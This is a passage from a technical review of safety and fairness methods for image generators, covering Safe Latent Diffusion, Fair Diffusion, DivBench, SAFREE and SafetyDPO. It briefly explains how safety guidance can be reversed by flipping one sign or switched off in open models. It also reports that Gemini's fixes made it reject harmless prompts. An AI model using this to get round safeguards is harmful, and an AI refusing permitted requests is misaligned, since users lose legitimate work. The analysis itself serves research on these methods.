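Each stronger setting lowered the share of flagged images in every category. Max reduced it by more than three quarters overall. The plain negative prompt did about as well as Medium, so Safe Latent Diffusion produced fewer flagged images than the negative prompt only at the two strongest settings.

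Max outperformed the negative prompt even though their formulas are similar. Momentum probably accounts for much of the difference, since it can nearly double the push away from the unwanted concepts. This is a guess, because the group illustrated the effect of each parameter with sample pictures but gave no rates for Max without momentum. A negative prompt with a comparable boost might have closed part of the gap.

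The averages also don't show how much the results vary between prompts. The researchers estimated how many images would be flagged as inappropriate for the worst of 25 prompts from I2P. The share was 96% without protection, 72% with Strong and still 60% with Max, the highest setting.

The measurement is unreliable at this level, so it is hard to tell how bad those remaining pictures are. Schramowski and colleagues note that Q16 flags some harmless images, with a false positive rate roughly equal to the rates they report for Max. If Q16 flags 9% of harmless images and every inappropriate one, the true share of inappropriate images was about 33% without protection, 4% with Strong and zero with Max. But the researchers give no count of images that people checked. Q16 also misses some harmful images, as the test by Qu and colleagues showed, so some of the 91% that passed may be harmful.

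The lab also created most of the evaluation itself. It selected the prompts, trained Q16 and wrote the safety text, which creates a risk of shared blind spots. Stable Diffusion's text encoder and Q16's image encoder both come from CLIP, so the guidance and the classifier may both miss a kind of cruelty that CLIP represents poorly. NudeNet doesn't rely on CLIP, but the group used it only to detect exposed genitalia. The lab's role doesn't make the comparison with the negative prompt unfair, since it tested both methods the same way.

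An outside group has reproduced the main result. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran Max on I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the share of flagged images fell from 42.2% to 12.7%. They used the same classifiers as the original study, Q16 and NudeNet, so the replication does not test whether those classifiers are accurate.

### One list for every kind of harm

Xiang and colleagues also found that a single list of terms for all categories can protect less well than a list for the relevant category. On a set of sexual prompts, the unprotected model produced harmful images 67.2% of the time. The rate fell to 48.8% when the safety text contained the terms for all categories, and to 3.2% when it contained only the sexual terms. With only the terms for hate, the rate rose from 67.2% to 72.4%.

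Suppose, for example, that sexual content lies in the direction (1, 0) and hate in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Pushing a picture away from hate moves it by (0.6, −0.8), which takes it 0.6 towards sexual content. The average of the two directions is (0.2, 0.4). Pushing away from this average reduces sexual content by 0.2, only a fifth as much as pushing away from sexual content alone. The network doesn't average its estimates for the 20 terms, but Xiang and colleagues measured the directions for different categories and found that some pointed in opposing ways, and that these relationships changed from step to step.

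The damage depends on the kind of prompt. On violent prompts, the full list lowered the rate from 52.8% to 13.6%, not far from the 6.2% achieved with terms for violence alone. On I2P, the Darmstadt group's full list also worked well for sexual content. A long list can evidently protect against many harms at once, but adding a term may weaken protection against something already on the list, which a developer editing the text would hardly expect.

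They compute a separate direction for each category and, at every step, apply only the one closest to the prompt's direction. This lowered the rate on I2P from 12.7% to 10.2%, but it slows generation because each category needs its own noise estimate, instead of one for the whole list.

### The effect on harmless pictures

Schramowski and colleagues' measurements do not clearly support the claim in their abstract that the method has no adverse effect on image quality. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs and is lower when the two are more alike. On 30,000 ordinary image captions, FID rose from 14.43 without protection to 15.81 with Weak, 16.90 with Medium, 18.28 with Strong and 18.76 with Max.

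The figure changed even though ordinary captions give the program nothing to suppress, because the threshold test compares individual numbers and doesn't check whether a prompt is dangerous. With Max, nearly all the numbers pass, so the program also alters pictures of kitchens and dogs. The fit between pictures and captions worsened less, with the distance between them in CLIP's embedding space rising from 0.75 to 0.76. Xiang and colleagues found a somewhat larger loss with Max on 1,000 harmless captions, where the similarity score fell from 31.43 to 29.22.

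FID scores don't always match people's preferences, so the Darmstadt group also ran a user study. They used 200 prompts from DrawBench, a standard collection for testing image generators, and made ten pairs of pictures for each prompt. Each pair had one picture made with safety guidance and one made without it. Three online workers judged each pair, choosing the better picture or saying that they were indifferent. In a separate task, others judged which picture fitted the text better.

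The paper reports that users rated the protected picture as better or equal in 62–64% of the answers on quality and 59–61% of those on fit. The researchers concluded that users slightly preferred the protected pictures. These percentages don't support that, because they count every tie in favour of the method. Choosing at random among the three options would have produced 67%. With Max, users preferred the unprotected picture in 36.4% of the answers on quality. Whether they preferred the protected one more often depends on how many of the other 63.6% were ties.

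In their appendix, Schramowski and colleagues report that stronger settings moved people from indifference towards preferring the protected pictures. They suspect this happened because the guidance made the content more cheerful, with happy pets, for example. That is plausible and would fit with the higher FID, since pictures can become more pleasant while looking less like real photographs. It would also mean that the guidance changes the mood of harmless pictures, which some users may not want if, say, they asked for a gloomy street.

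### What remained of the country bias

The group then repeated the country experiment with the Strong setting. The share of nude images fell from over 75% to 12.0% for Japan and from 35% to 9.25% on average. Japan's share therefore went from more than twice the average to 1.3 times the average. The remaining gap of less than three percentage points could easily be chance, since there were only 100 images per country.

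The bias persisted, however. Across the 50 countries, the shares with and without guidance had a rank correlation of 0.52, so the countries with the most nudity before guidance still tended to have the most afterwards. This is to be expected, because the method pushes every picture away from nudity, which lowers all the rates, but has no mechanism to equalize them. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledged that guidance alone was not enough and that such biases also had to be identified and reduced in the training data.

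### Whether to filter the training data

This conclusion is in slight tension with another of the paper's recommendations, not to remove all objectionable images from the training data. The group reasoned that safety guidance depends on the model's knowledge of what it should avoid. If a model had never learned what blood looks like, its noise estimate for "blood" would contain no useful information, and subtracting it would not help. The group assumed that complete removal would weaken the ability to suppress such content, and suggested research on balanced datasets instead. It did want developers to curate the data further where they are badly skewed, as for the country prompts.

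The group's argument is strongest if filtering is always incomplete, because a model that can't depict blood doesn't need protection against it. In that case, some objectionable material will get through, or the model will assemble it from harmless parts, and a developer will need guidance that works. In the lab's 2026 *No Safe Dose* experiment, discarding every flagged training image left most of the unsafe output in place, which supports the premise that filtering is incomplete.

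In November 2022, just as the Darmstadt group was finishing its paper, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0. The company said it had trained the model from scratch on a part of LAION-5B from which it had filtered explicit pornography with LAION's own detector. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*, Emad Mostaque, who headed the company at the time, explained that content is difficult to remove from a trained model and much easier to add.

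Users objected, and Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, described the company's choices as controversial even though the pictures were noticeably better. Stability AI soon loosened the filter. The detector gives each image a probability of being unsafe, and the cut-off for version 2.0 was 0.1, strict enough to discard many harmless pictures. According to the model description in Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*, the company trained version 2.1 further with a cut-off of 0.98, which excludes only images rated almost certain to be unsafe.

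The Darmstadt group also tested version 2.0. The table gives the share of nude images for the country prompts and the share of flagged images for I2P. The guidance results for I2P are from the Max setting.

| Test | Version 1.4 | 1.4 with guidance | Version 2.0 | 2.0 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country prompts | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| I2P, sexual content | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
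| I2P, all prompts | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

For the country prompts, filtering removed two thirds of the nudity, guidance removed three quarters, and the combination removed five sixths. On I2P as a whole, filtering made no difference. Schramowski and colleagues concluded that guidance on the old model outperformed filtering alone and that combining the two worked best.

The comparison favours guidance, though. Stability AI had filtered only for pornography, so there was no reason to expect less violence or hate from version 2.0, while the safety text covered all seven categories. LAION had also published Q16's labels for other inappropriate content, and a comparison with a model trained without those images would have been fairer. Version 2.0 has a different text encoder, so even the improvement on the country prompts may not come entirely from the filter. The small improvement for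 sexual content on I2P is weaker evidence against filtering than it seems, because Q16 may have flagged many of those images for reasons other than nudity.

The same table is also evidence against the group's assumption that filtering weakens a model's ability to suppress sexual content. Guidance reduced the share of flagged images for the sexual prompts by 83% on both versions, whereas the assumption implies that it should have worked less well on version 2.0. The new model may have kept enough knowledge for guidance to work, because the filter surely missed some pornography and, as the group had noted, was not applied to the text encoder's training data. Removing every pornographic image might still have the effect that the researchers feared. But a developer can evidently filter strictly and use guidance afterwards, so their argument is a poor reason to leave pornography in a dataset.

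Filtering the training data is also harder to undo than safety guidance, an advantage the table doesn't show. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the guidance, and Hugging Face documents that a safety scale below 1 turns it off. The researchers had seen on Lexica how readily an operator does without a safety checker. Guidance can protect people from pictures they didn't ask for, such as the nude images for "japanese body", but it won't stop someone who wants them. If the training data have been filtered, that person has to find suitable images and train the model further. Keeping objectionable images so that a model can recognise them can't be justified for child sexual abuse material, which Thiel found in LAION-5B a year later.

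### Censorship and reversed guidance

Schramowski and colleagues warned of two ways to misuse their method. One is to reverse the guidance by adding the safety term instead of subtracting it, which takes no training and only a change of one sign in the program. In the first numerical example above, the result would then be 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 + 0.205), or about 3.14, almost twice the value without any protection. The model would add violence or nudity to pictures whose prompts mentioned neither. The danger is limited because people who want such pictures can already get them from an unprotected model, but reversed guidance could produce them from prompts that a filter would not block.

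The other danger is censorship. The safety text can contain any words, so an operator could list a religious symbol, a politician or a protest movement as easily as "cruelty". Users might never find out, because the program would leave these things out of the picture without showing a black square or refusing the request. A safety checker is cruder, but users can see when it has blocked an image.

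The researchers therefore urged everyone using the method to disclose what they suppress. The released program supports this by returning the active safety text with every image, although an operator doesn't have to pass it on. The researchers also pointed out that people disagree about what is inappropriate, and that what the model treats as inappropriate may reflect the groups who dominate its training data. With safety guidance, people can at least debate the list of suppressed concepts. It is much harder to inspect what the network associates with each word on the list, and the country prompts show that these associations can be far from what a user means.

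## 2023–2025: Fair Diffusion and control over who appears in images

Safe Latent Diffusion could suppress nudity but could not equalize its frequency across countries. In early 2023 the lab published two methods that give more control. Semantic guidance (SEGA) can add a concept to a picture as well as remove one. Fair Diffusion uses SEGA to set how often women and men, or people of different ages, appear in a series of pictures. Someone has to decide which proportion is right, a question that mostly doesn't arise when removing gore.

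### Adding and removing concepts

Brack and colleagues described semantic guidance in *SEGA* (2023). It generalises the safety term of Safe Latent Diffusion to any concept that a user can name, such as "glasses" or "smile". At each step, the program adds a semantic term to the result of classifier-free guidance. The term has a separate value for each number in the compressed picture:

semantic term = ± edit scale × (concept estimate − no-prompt estimate), where this difference is among the largest

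semantic term = 0 everywhere else

The plus sign adds the concept and the minus sign removes it. Suppose a picture had only five numbers, with differences of 0.02, −0.30, 0.04, −0.01 and 0.03, and the developer wanted to change the fifth of them with the largest differences. The program ignores the signs when it ranks the differences, so it selects the second number, whose difference is −0.30. With an edit scale of 5, it adds −1.5 to that number to put glasses on a face, or +1.5 to remove them, and leaves the other four numbers unchanged.

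The researchers found that changing 1–5% of the numbers is enough for most edits, or at most about 820 of the 16,384 in Stable Diffusion. Changing the style of a whole picture takes about 10%. Because each concept affects so few numbers, several can act at once. The program adds up their semantic terms, so subtracting "male" and adding "female" turns a portrait of a king into a portrait of a queen. Warm-up and momentum work as before.

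Because this rule ignores signs, it avoids the flaw in Safe Latent Diffusion's threshold. But it also drops a useful feature of the older rule, which was meant to check whether the prompt was heading towards the unwanted concept. SEGA always changes the same share of the picture, even if a user asks it to remove violence from a photo of a kitchen.

In the main test, the researchers edited ten features in 250 generated portraits. Where most annotators agreed on what they saw, the requested feature appeared in 95% of cases, and gender edits always succeeded. When the researchers combined four edits, all four succeeded in 91% of the portraits for one combination and 76% for another. SEGA also works as a safety method, lowering the share of flagged images on the I2P prompts from 38% to 11% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 38% to 15% with DeepFloyd IF, a generator that works directly on pixels.

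### A draw for every picture

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, turned this editing tool into a way of controlling proportions. Their co-authors included Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face. The method has three steps:

1. The program looks for a known occupation in the prompt, such as "firefighter". A lookup table lists the occupations and the instructions for each.
2. It draws an attribute at random, for example "female person" or "male person", with probabilities that the user has set.
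3. It generates the picture from the original prompt, with one semantic term that pushes towards the drawn attribute and another that pushes away from the alternative.

Suppose the target is 50% women in 100 pictures of firefighters, and that without guidance 10 would show women and 90 men. The program makes its draw without this information, so it guides about 5 of the 10 pictures of women towards "male person" and about 45 of the 90 pictures of men towards "female person". If the guidance always works, the series ends up with about 50 women (5 unchanged and 45 changed). The program has changed the apparent gender in about 50 pictures, although 40 changes would have been enough.

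The number of women will rarely be exactly 50, because the draws are random. Even with perfect guidance, about one series in 28 would have fewer than 40 women or more than 60. An operator who needs exactly half could alternate between the two instructions.

The researchers preferred guidance to inserting "female" into the prompt because guidance changes less of the picture. In their examples, a firefighter edited with guidance keeps the same helmet, pose and background, while a reworded prompt often produces a different scene. They showed this with sample pictures but did not measure the difference.

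### The audit of Stable Diffusion

Before correcting the model, the group looked for gender bias in its training data, its generated images and CLIP. *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. The group used CLIP to search LAION-5B for images that matched "A photo of the face of a …", followed by one of 150 occupations, and found 1.83 million. They then used FairFace, a face classifier, to label the people in them as female or male. Women were less common in the images for science and engineering occupations than in those for the arts and caregiving.

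The group tested CLIP with a version of the word association test that compares images instead of words. The table gives the effect sizes, where a positive number means that CLIP associates the first group of people more closely with the first topic.

| People compared | Career or family | Science or arts | Engineering or caregiving | Pictures per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 40 |
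| White men and Black women | 0.99 | 1.48 | 1.57 | 3 |

Three pictures per group are far too few to establish the researchers' conclusion that skin colour amplifies the gender bias. There are only 20 ways to divide six pictures into two groups of three, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in 20. The researchers also tested CLIP's image encoder, whereas Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder. The two share an embedding space, so bias in the image encoder makes bias in the text encoder plausible, but this test doesn't measure it.

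For the third part of the audit, the group generated 250 pictures for each occupation with Stable Diffusion 1.5, or 37,500 in total. The gender imbalance was stronger than in the training images for 56% of the occupations, about the same for 22% and weaker for 22%. Stable Diffusion therefore often exaggerates the stereotypes in its data. The comparison depends on CLIP having found a representative sample of the training images, and the researchers acknowledged that CLIP's own bias may have affected the search.

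### Before and after guidance

The group then generated another 37,500 pictures with Fair Diffusion and a target of 50% women, counting 46% to 54% as balanced. It divided the occupations into 64 with mostly women in the training images and 86 with mostly men, since the two kinds of imbalance would otherwise cancel out. Without guidance, the median share of women in both sets was well outside the balanced range and further from 50% than in the training images. With guidance, both medians were within the range, as were all six occupations that the paper shows individually, including firefighter, teacher and designer.

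Some of the 150 occupations stayed outside the range. The researchers suggested that gender isn't binary and can't be read from appearance alone, and pointed to cases such as "dishwasher", which mostly produced pictures of the machine. Chance is a simpler explanation for many of these misses. With 250 random draws per occupation, about 28 of the 150 would miss the range even if the guidance never failed.

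A target of 50% is also the easiest one to hit, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the guidance succeeds with probability f when it pushes towards women and m when it pushes towards men, and p is the chance of drawing "female person", then

share of women = p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − m)

If guidance succeeds only 80% of the time in both directions, a target share of p = 0.5 still produces 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, because the errors cancel. A target of p = 0.7 produces 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, which is 0.08 too low. In occupations that the model depicts mostly as male, guidance towards women probably fails more often than guidance towards men, so the errors wouldn't cancel completely and the good results are some evidence that the guidance works. But the researchers state that users can set any proportion, such as 70 to 30, and all their published tests use equal shares.

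The results depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. The group tried four alternative wordings, including "female gender" with "gender" subtracted, and none brought both medians into the balanced range. Stable Diffusion seemed to represent the words "gender" and "non-binary" poorly. "Homosexual" and "gay" mostly produced male couples, and the researchers had to use "lesbian" to get female couples. Users can therefore balance only groups that the generator already represents well.

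FairFace has a similar limit, because it classifies every face as female or male. This excludes non-binary people, as the researchers acknowledged, and treats appearance as identity. FairFace is fairly accurate at measuring how viewers perceive a face. In a later check by the lab, it agreed with human labels for 93.2% of 250 generated pictures and with self-reported gender for 97.3% of real photos. Its mistakes make imbalances look smaller than they are. If it misjudged 6.8% of both women and men, a series with 10% women would appear to have about 15%.

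### Who decides what is fair

Friedrich and colleagues define fairness as statistical parity. For firefighters and gender, their formula is

P(firefighter | woman) = P(firefighter | man)

The audit tests whether each group makes up an equal share of the pictures for an occupation, which is not quite what the formula requires. If a collection has 800 pictures of men and 200 of women, and 10% of each show firefighters, the formula holds. But 80 of the firefighters are men and 20 are women, which is unfair by the audit's standard. The two standards give the same result only if the whole collection has as many women as men.

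The group also used Fair Diffusion to balance age, with the ranges 0–19, 20–39 and 40 or over. Stable Diffusion had shown mostly people in the middle range, and Fair Diffusion brought each range close to a third. But equal shares can be a poor target for some of the occupations included, such as dentist and civil engineer, because few people under 20 do those jobs.

Friedrich and colleagues write that a user could copy a country's employment statistics, or deliberately show a larger share of women in a job than it has today, to encourage girls to consider it. They don't argue for any proportion, including an equal one, and call it an open question what world an AI system should reflect. *FairGen* (2025), which describes another method of this kind, also leaves the definition of a fair distribution out of its scope.

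This is reasonable for a research tool, but it leaves the hardest decision to whoever fills in the lookup table. The papers describe the method as giving control back to users, but they also propose building the table into commercial services, where the provider would set the proportions and users might never see them. Someone who asks for a single picture can't tell whether a random draw influenced it. As with the safety text, an operator can also reverse the method to strengthen stereotypes.

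In Fair Diffusion, a person sets the target, not the model, as with the list of concepts in Safe Latent Diffusion. The training data contain the stereotype that the target is meant to correct.

### Lookup tables, running time and retraining

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* that Fair Diffusion does nothing about an occupation missing from its table. This is a strong objection, since people can describe a job without naming it. Their second objection, that earlier methods give no control over proportions, is wrong for Fair Diffusion, because its probabilities are adjustable, though the lab hasn't tested unequal ones.

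Shen and colleagues' method retrains part of the generator. It produces a batch of pictures, has a classifier estimate the gender of each face, and finds the smallest changes that would make the batch match the target. Suppose the estimated probabilities of "female" for four pictures are 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the target is half women. The smallest change is to keep the first as a woman and turn the second into one. Training then adjusts the model towards this result, with a penalty for changing the rest of the picture. Shen and colleagues balanced gender and race this way while setting age to 75% young and 25% old, which is a harder test than equal shares. They also report that the correction carries over to prompts with new styles and contexts.

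*Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping* (2023), by Jia Li and colleagues, uses a lighter form of training that leaves the diffusion model unchanged and trains a small linear layer to adjust the prompt's embedding. A detector bypasses this layer when the prompt already states the attribute, such as gender, so a request for a male nurse should produce one.

Fair Diffusion needs no training, and a user can change the target by editing a number, but it makes every picture slower to generate. Ordinary guidance needs two noise estimates per step, and the two attributes add two more, which doubles the work. *FairFlow* (2026) measured an extra 6.0 seconds for Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 0.056 seconds for its own method, which intervenes in only a few layers of the network. Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion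 Models*, also avoid retraining and report negligible overhead, though they tested only nurses, firefighters and CEOs. Fair Diffusion suits people who want to try out different targets, but for a company that generates millions of pictures towards a fixed target, retraining once or using one of these faster methods makes more sense.

### The same job in nine languages

A simpler remedy would be to write prompts in neutral language. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*. Katharina Hämmerl had already compared the moral scores of language models across languages. Their benchmark, MAGBIG, has 3,630 prompts in nine languages, covering 150 occupations and 20 adjectives such as "ambitious". They generated 100 pictures per prompt with each of five multilingual models, more than 1.8 million in total.

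The bias score is the average distance from an equal split:

bias = average over all prompts of |share of women − 0.5|

If 90% of the nurses and 10% of the pilots are women, both shares are 0.4 away from an equal split, so the score is 0.4. Without the absolute value, the two differences would cancel and the score would be zero.

All five models showed clear bias in every language they supported. The strength of the bias varied between languages, with no clear link to grammar. MultiFusion, for example, was considerably more biased in Spanish than in French, although both languages have masculine and feminine nouns. The researchers compared the scores with those of a model that tosses a coin for each picture. The expected score for 100 tosses is about 0.04, but they simulated twice the correct spread, which gives about 0.08. This error makes the bias look closer to chance than it is, so it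 doesn't undermine the finding that the models are biased.

Neutral wording, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" instead of "accountant", lowered the bias on average but left much of it in place. The longer prompts also produced fewer portraits. MultiFusion needed a median of 122 attempts to produce 100 visible faces, up from 109. In German, the researchers tried the gender star, which joins the masculine and feminine forms of a noun with an asterisk. This mostly made the people in the pictures look more female, probably because the text encoder splits such a word into the masculine stem, the star and the feminine ending, which are the same pieces as in the feminine word except for the star.

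Explicitly feminine nouns, by contrast, produced almost only women in every language. The models could evidently depict female firefighters but didn't unless asked. Fair Diffusion was designed for this situation, and the researchers report that it worked much better than neutral wording.

A model can score low on bias while failing to follow its prompts. When the group wrote prompts in languages that a model hadn't learned, the bias scores fell almost to the level of chance, but the images no longer matched the prompts.

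### Popes and Vikings

In February 2024 Google suspended image generation in Gemini, its AI assistant, after people complained about historically inaccurate pictures. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) recall in *Beyond Overcorrection* that Gemini had produced racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, and female popes. Google had wanted its pictures to show a wider range of people. According to the paper, Google's attempts to fix the problem then made the system reject harmless prompts.

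The lab built a benchmark called DivBench to measure this kind of error along with the older one. It has 60 entries. Twenty, such as "farmer" and "CEO", leave gender and race open. Another twenty imply a gender, such as "nun" and "pope", and the last twenty imply an origin, such as "samurai" and "Maasai person". The researchers generate 100 pictures for each entry, and a model that can interpret images assigns each person one of two genders and one of four racial groups. Then they calculate

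precision = correct groups shown / all groups shown

recall = correct groups shown / all groups that should appear

If a generator shows both men and women as popes, only one of the two groups is correct, so its precision for gender is 1/2 and its recall is 1. If it shows only men as farmers, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2. The formulas count groups, not pictures, so a generator that shows women as half of all farmers gets the same scores as one that shows them just often enough to be counted.

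Nearly all the models had high precision and much lower recall, so despite the publicity about Gemini, most image generators still showed too little variety rather than too much. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall and the best combined score, but it was also more likely than the others to add diversity where it didn't belong. Brack, a co-author, now works on Firefly.

When the group applied Fair Diffusion at random to Stable Diffusion 3.5, it increased variety but also produced inappropriate results. The test version had no lookup table, so it steered images of popes as readily as images of CEOs. The original method would not have steered images of popes unless its table included them. But a table that only recognises occupations would still make half of the firefighters women for the prompt "a firefighter in a Viking costume, with his beard on fire", even though "his" specifies a man.

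To solve this, the researchers asked a language model, Llama 3, several times which genders and origins are possible for the person in the prompt, and took the majority answer. The program then either guided only the open attributes or wrote a suitable attribute into the prompt. Both versions avoided most of the inappropriate changes while keeping the added variety. Rewriting the prompt scored higher than guidance on precision, recall and the combined score.

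This result, from the same lab, weakens the case for Fair Diffusion. It is consistent with MAGBIG, which used neutral wording, whereas the rewritten prompts name the attribute explicitly. Guidance may still be better at preserving the rest of a picture, which DivBench doesn't measure. But someone who only wants a varied set of farmers can get it by rewriting the prompt, without the extra noise estimates that guidance requires.

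DivBench doesn't settle what the right proportions are, and some of its labels are debatable. It lists "president of the United States" as male because no woman has held the office. That is correct for a history book, but the office is open to women, and a film-maker might well want a female president. It also lists "Olympic medal winner" as having a fixed race, which is hard to explain, since medallists come from all over the world. In the automatic version, Llama 3 makes such decisions for each prompt, based on what it has learned from human text.

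## 2023–2026: how safety guidance compares with other methods

Rewriting the prompt worked better than guidance for varying the people in a picture. Guidance has compared better with other methods at suppressing unsafe content, but it now has many competitors. Some of the newest image generators also lack part of the calculation it relies on.

### Eleven generators

The original tests of Safe Latent Diffusion covered only Stable Diffusion. In *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) ran the I2P prompts through 11 open models. Four were official versions of Stable Diffusion, three were variants trained further by other developers, two combined Stable Diffusion with a new text encoder, and two had a different design. For each prompt, each model made ten pictures without protection, ten with a negative prompt and ten with semantic guidance, more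 than 1.5 million in total. Both methods used Safe Latent Diffusion's list of 20 unwanted concepts. The table gives the share of pictures that Q16 or NudeNet flagged.

| Model | No protection | Negative prompt | Semantic guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Variant tuned for sexualised images | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
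| AltDiffusion | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| MultiFusion | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Paella | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Semantic guidance did at least as well as negative prompts on every model, and its lead was largest on the two models with the most unsafe output. The researchers tuned semantic guidance to change pictures about as much as the Strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, but they used negative prompts in their default form, so a stronger negative prompt might have reduced that lead.

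MultiFusion uses the same image network as Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its text encoder builds on a language model. With guidance, its rate was a third of Stable Diffusion's. Brack and colleagues, some of whom had helped build MultiFusion, concluded that a generator suppresses unwanted concepts better if it captures the meaning of the text describing them. AltDiffusion fits this explanation, since it uses a multilingual version of CLIP instead of a language model and did no better than Stable Diffusion 1.4.

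As in the lab's earlier tests, guidance still worked on a model whose training data had been filtered. Stability AI had filtered the training data of version 2.1 for pornography, and guidance reduced the share of images flagged for sexual prompts to 3%, compared with 5% for version 1.4.

### Filtering prompts and checking finished pictures

A developer can also intervene before or after generation. A prompt filter looks for banned words or has a language model judge the request. It takes very little compute and doesn't affect the prompts it accepts, but it may reject a harmless use of a banned word, and it misses prompts like "japanese body". A classifier that checks finished pictures can catch those cases. It doesn't change the pictures it accepts, but the program has to generate a picture before rejecting it.

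Both kinds of check can repair content instead of rejecting it. For *Where Should Knowledge Enter?*, Prasad, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) built a database that links hateful phrases to neutral replacements and to sample images. Replacing such phrases in the prompt lowered the share of hateful pictures from 31% to 17% on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. The share fell to 11% when the program also inspected a preview late in generation and, if necessary, went back several steps to blend in a neutral picture. Repainting suspicious patches of the finished picture brought it to 9%.

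Safe Latent Diffusion reached 18% in the same test, so rewriting prompts alone did about as well. The comparison favours the new system, because the researchers built its database around hate, the subject of the test. Hate is also easier to catch in a prompt than nudity the user never mentioned, because it often involves recognisable words. The result still supports their main argument that checks at different stages catch different failures.

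### Editing the text embeddings

SAFREE (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) works between the prompt and the image network. It starts with the embeddings of phrases that name an unwanted concept, such as "sexual acts" and "pornography". All combinations of these embeddings form the unsafe subspace. SAFREE then removes one token of the prompt at a time and measures how far the average of the remaining tokens lies from that subspace. If the distance is 0.9 after removing "nude" and 0.7 after removing any other token, then "nude" tied the prompt to the unsafe concept. SAFREE selects a token if removing it gives a distance more than 1% above the average for the other tokens.

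It then removes the part of the selected token's embedding that lies in the unsafe subspace, much as the 2016 debiasing method removed the gender direction from "nurse". A second projection keeps the result close to the prompt's other embeddings so that the image network can still use it. The program uses the edited embeddings for only some of the steps, and for more of them if the edit changed the prompt a lot.

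When the task was to suppress only nudity, SAFREE outperformed Safe Latent Diffusion. It lowered the attack success rate on I2P from 17.8% to 3.4%, while Safe Latent Diffusion's Max setting lowered it to 11.5%. SAFREE also did less damage to harmless pictures. Their CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits its caption, fell from 31.3 to 31.1 with SAFREE and to 28.5 with Max. Both methods took about 9.8 seconds per picture, compared with 6.8 for a model with altered weights.

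The order reverses when the methods have to suppress all seven I2P categories. Xiang and colleagues found that SAFREE left 20.0% of the pictures flagged and Max 12.7%, though SAFREE still preserved harmless pictures better. SAFREE is therefore the better choice for a developer worried only about nudity, but for a broad policy the choice depends on how much damage to harmless pictures is acceptable.

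### Changing the weights

Other methods change the model itself, so they don't add to the time needed to make each picture. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (ESD) describes a method closely related to safety guidance, which trains the network so that its noise estimate for an unwanted concept matches the original network's estimate after a push away from that concept. Yoon and colleagues measured about 75 minutes of training for ESD, which changed 95% of the weights. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) instead calculates new values for 2% of the weights directly, in about a second.

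Preference training teaches the model to choose a safe picture over an unsafe one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, which they first called SafetyDPO, had a language model write prompts about 723 harmful concepts and then remove the harmful part of each prompt with as few changes as possible. The generator made a picture for both versions. In training, the safe picture is the preferred answer even to the unsafe prompt. The loss depends on

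preference = change in error on the safe picture − change in error on the unsafe picture

where the error is that of the noise estimate, and the change is relative to the original model. If the error falls from 0.50 to 0.45 on the safe picture and rises from 0.50 to 0.60 on the unsafe one, the result is −0.05 − 0.10 = −0.15. Training makes this number as negative as possible, so the model becomes better at producing the safe picture and worse at producing the unsafe one. A second term uses the same pair of pictures with the harmless prompt, to preserve the model's normal abilities.

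The researchers trained a small add-on to the model's weights for each of seven categories, then merged the add-ons. On one graphics card, each add-on took about two hours to train for Stable Diffusion and 18 hours for SDXL. Training the model to answer unsafe prompts with a black picture, the closest equivalent to a chatbot's refusal, left 21% of the pictures unsafe, compared with 7% when it was trained to answer with safe alternatives.

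Liu and colleagues report that SafetyDPO lowered the share of flagged images on I2P from 36% to 11%, while Safe Latent Diffusion lowered it only to 19%. The Darmstadt group also got 19% with the Medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, so Liu and colleagues probably didn't use the Max setting. Xiang and colleagues did use Max, and they tested all the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same classifiers.

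| Method | What it changes | Flagged on I2P | CLIP score, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 42.2% | 31.43 |
| ESD | Weights | 42.0% | 31.35 |
| UCE | Weights | 26.7% | 29.12 |
| SafetyDPO | Weights | 13.7% | 30.61 |
| SAFREE | Text embeddings | 20.0% | 30.53 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | Noise estimate | 12.7% | 29.22 |

SafetyDPO protects about as well as Safe Latent Diffusion's Max setting, preserves harmless pictures better and doesn't slow the model down. Safe Latent Diffusion's remaining advantage is flexibility, since changing SafetyDPO's policy requires new pictures and more training.

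ESD may have done poorly because the researchers asked it to erase the full list of 20 terms. Liu and colleagues used the seven category names instead, and ESD lowered the flagged share from 36% to 25%. When they gave ESD, UCE and Safe Latent Diffusion all 723 concepts, all three failed.

Determined users can defeat any of these defences, and anyone who runs an open model can switch them off.

### Conflicts between unsafe concepts

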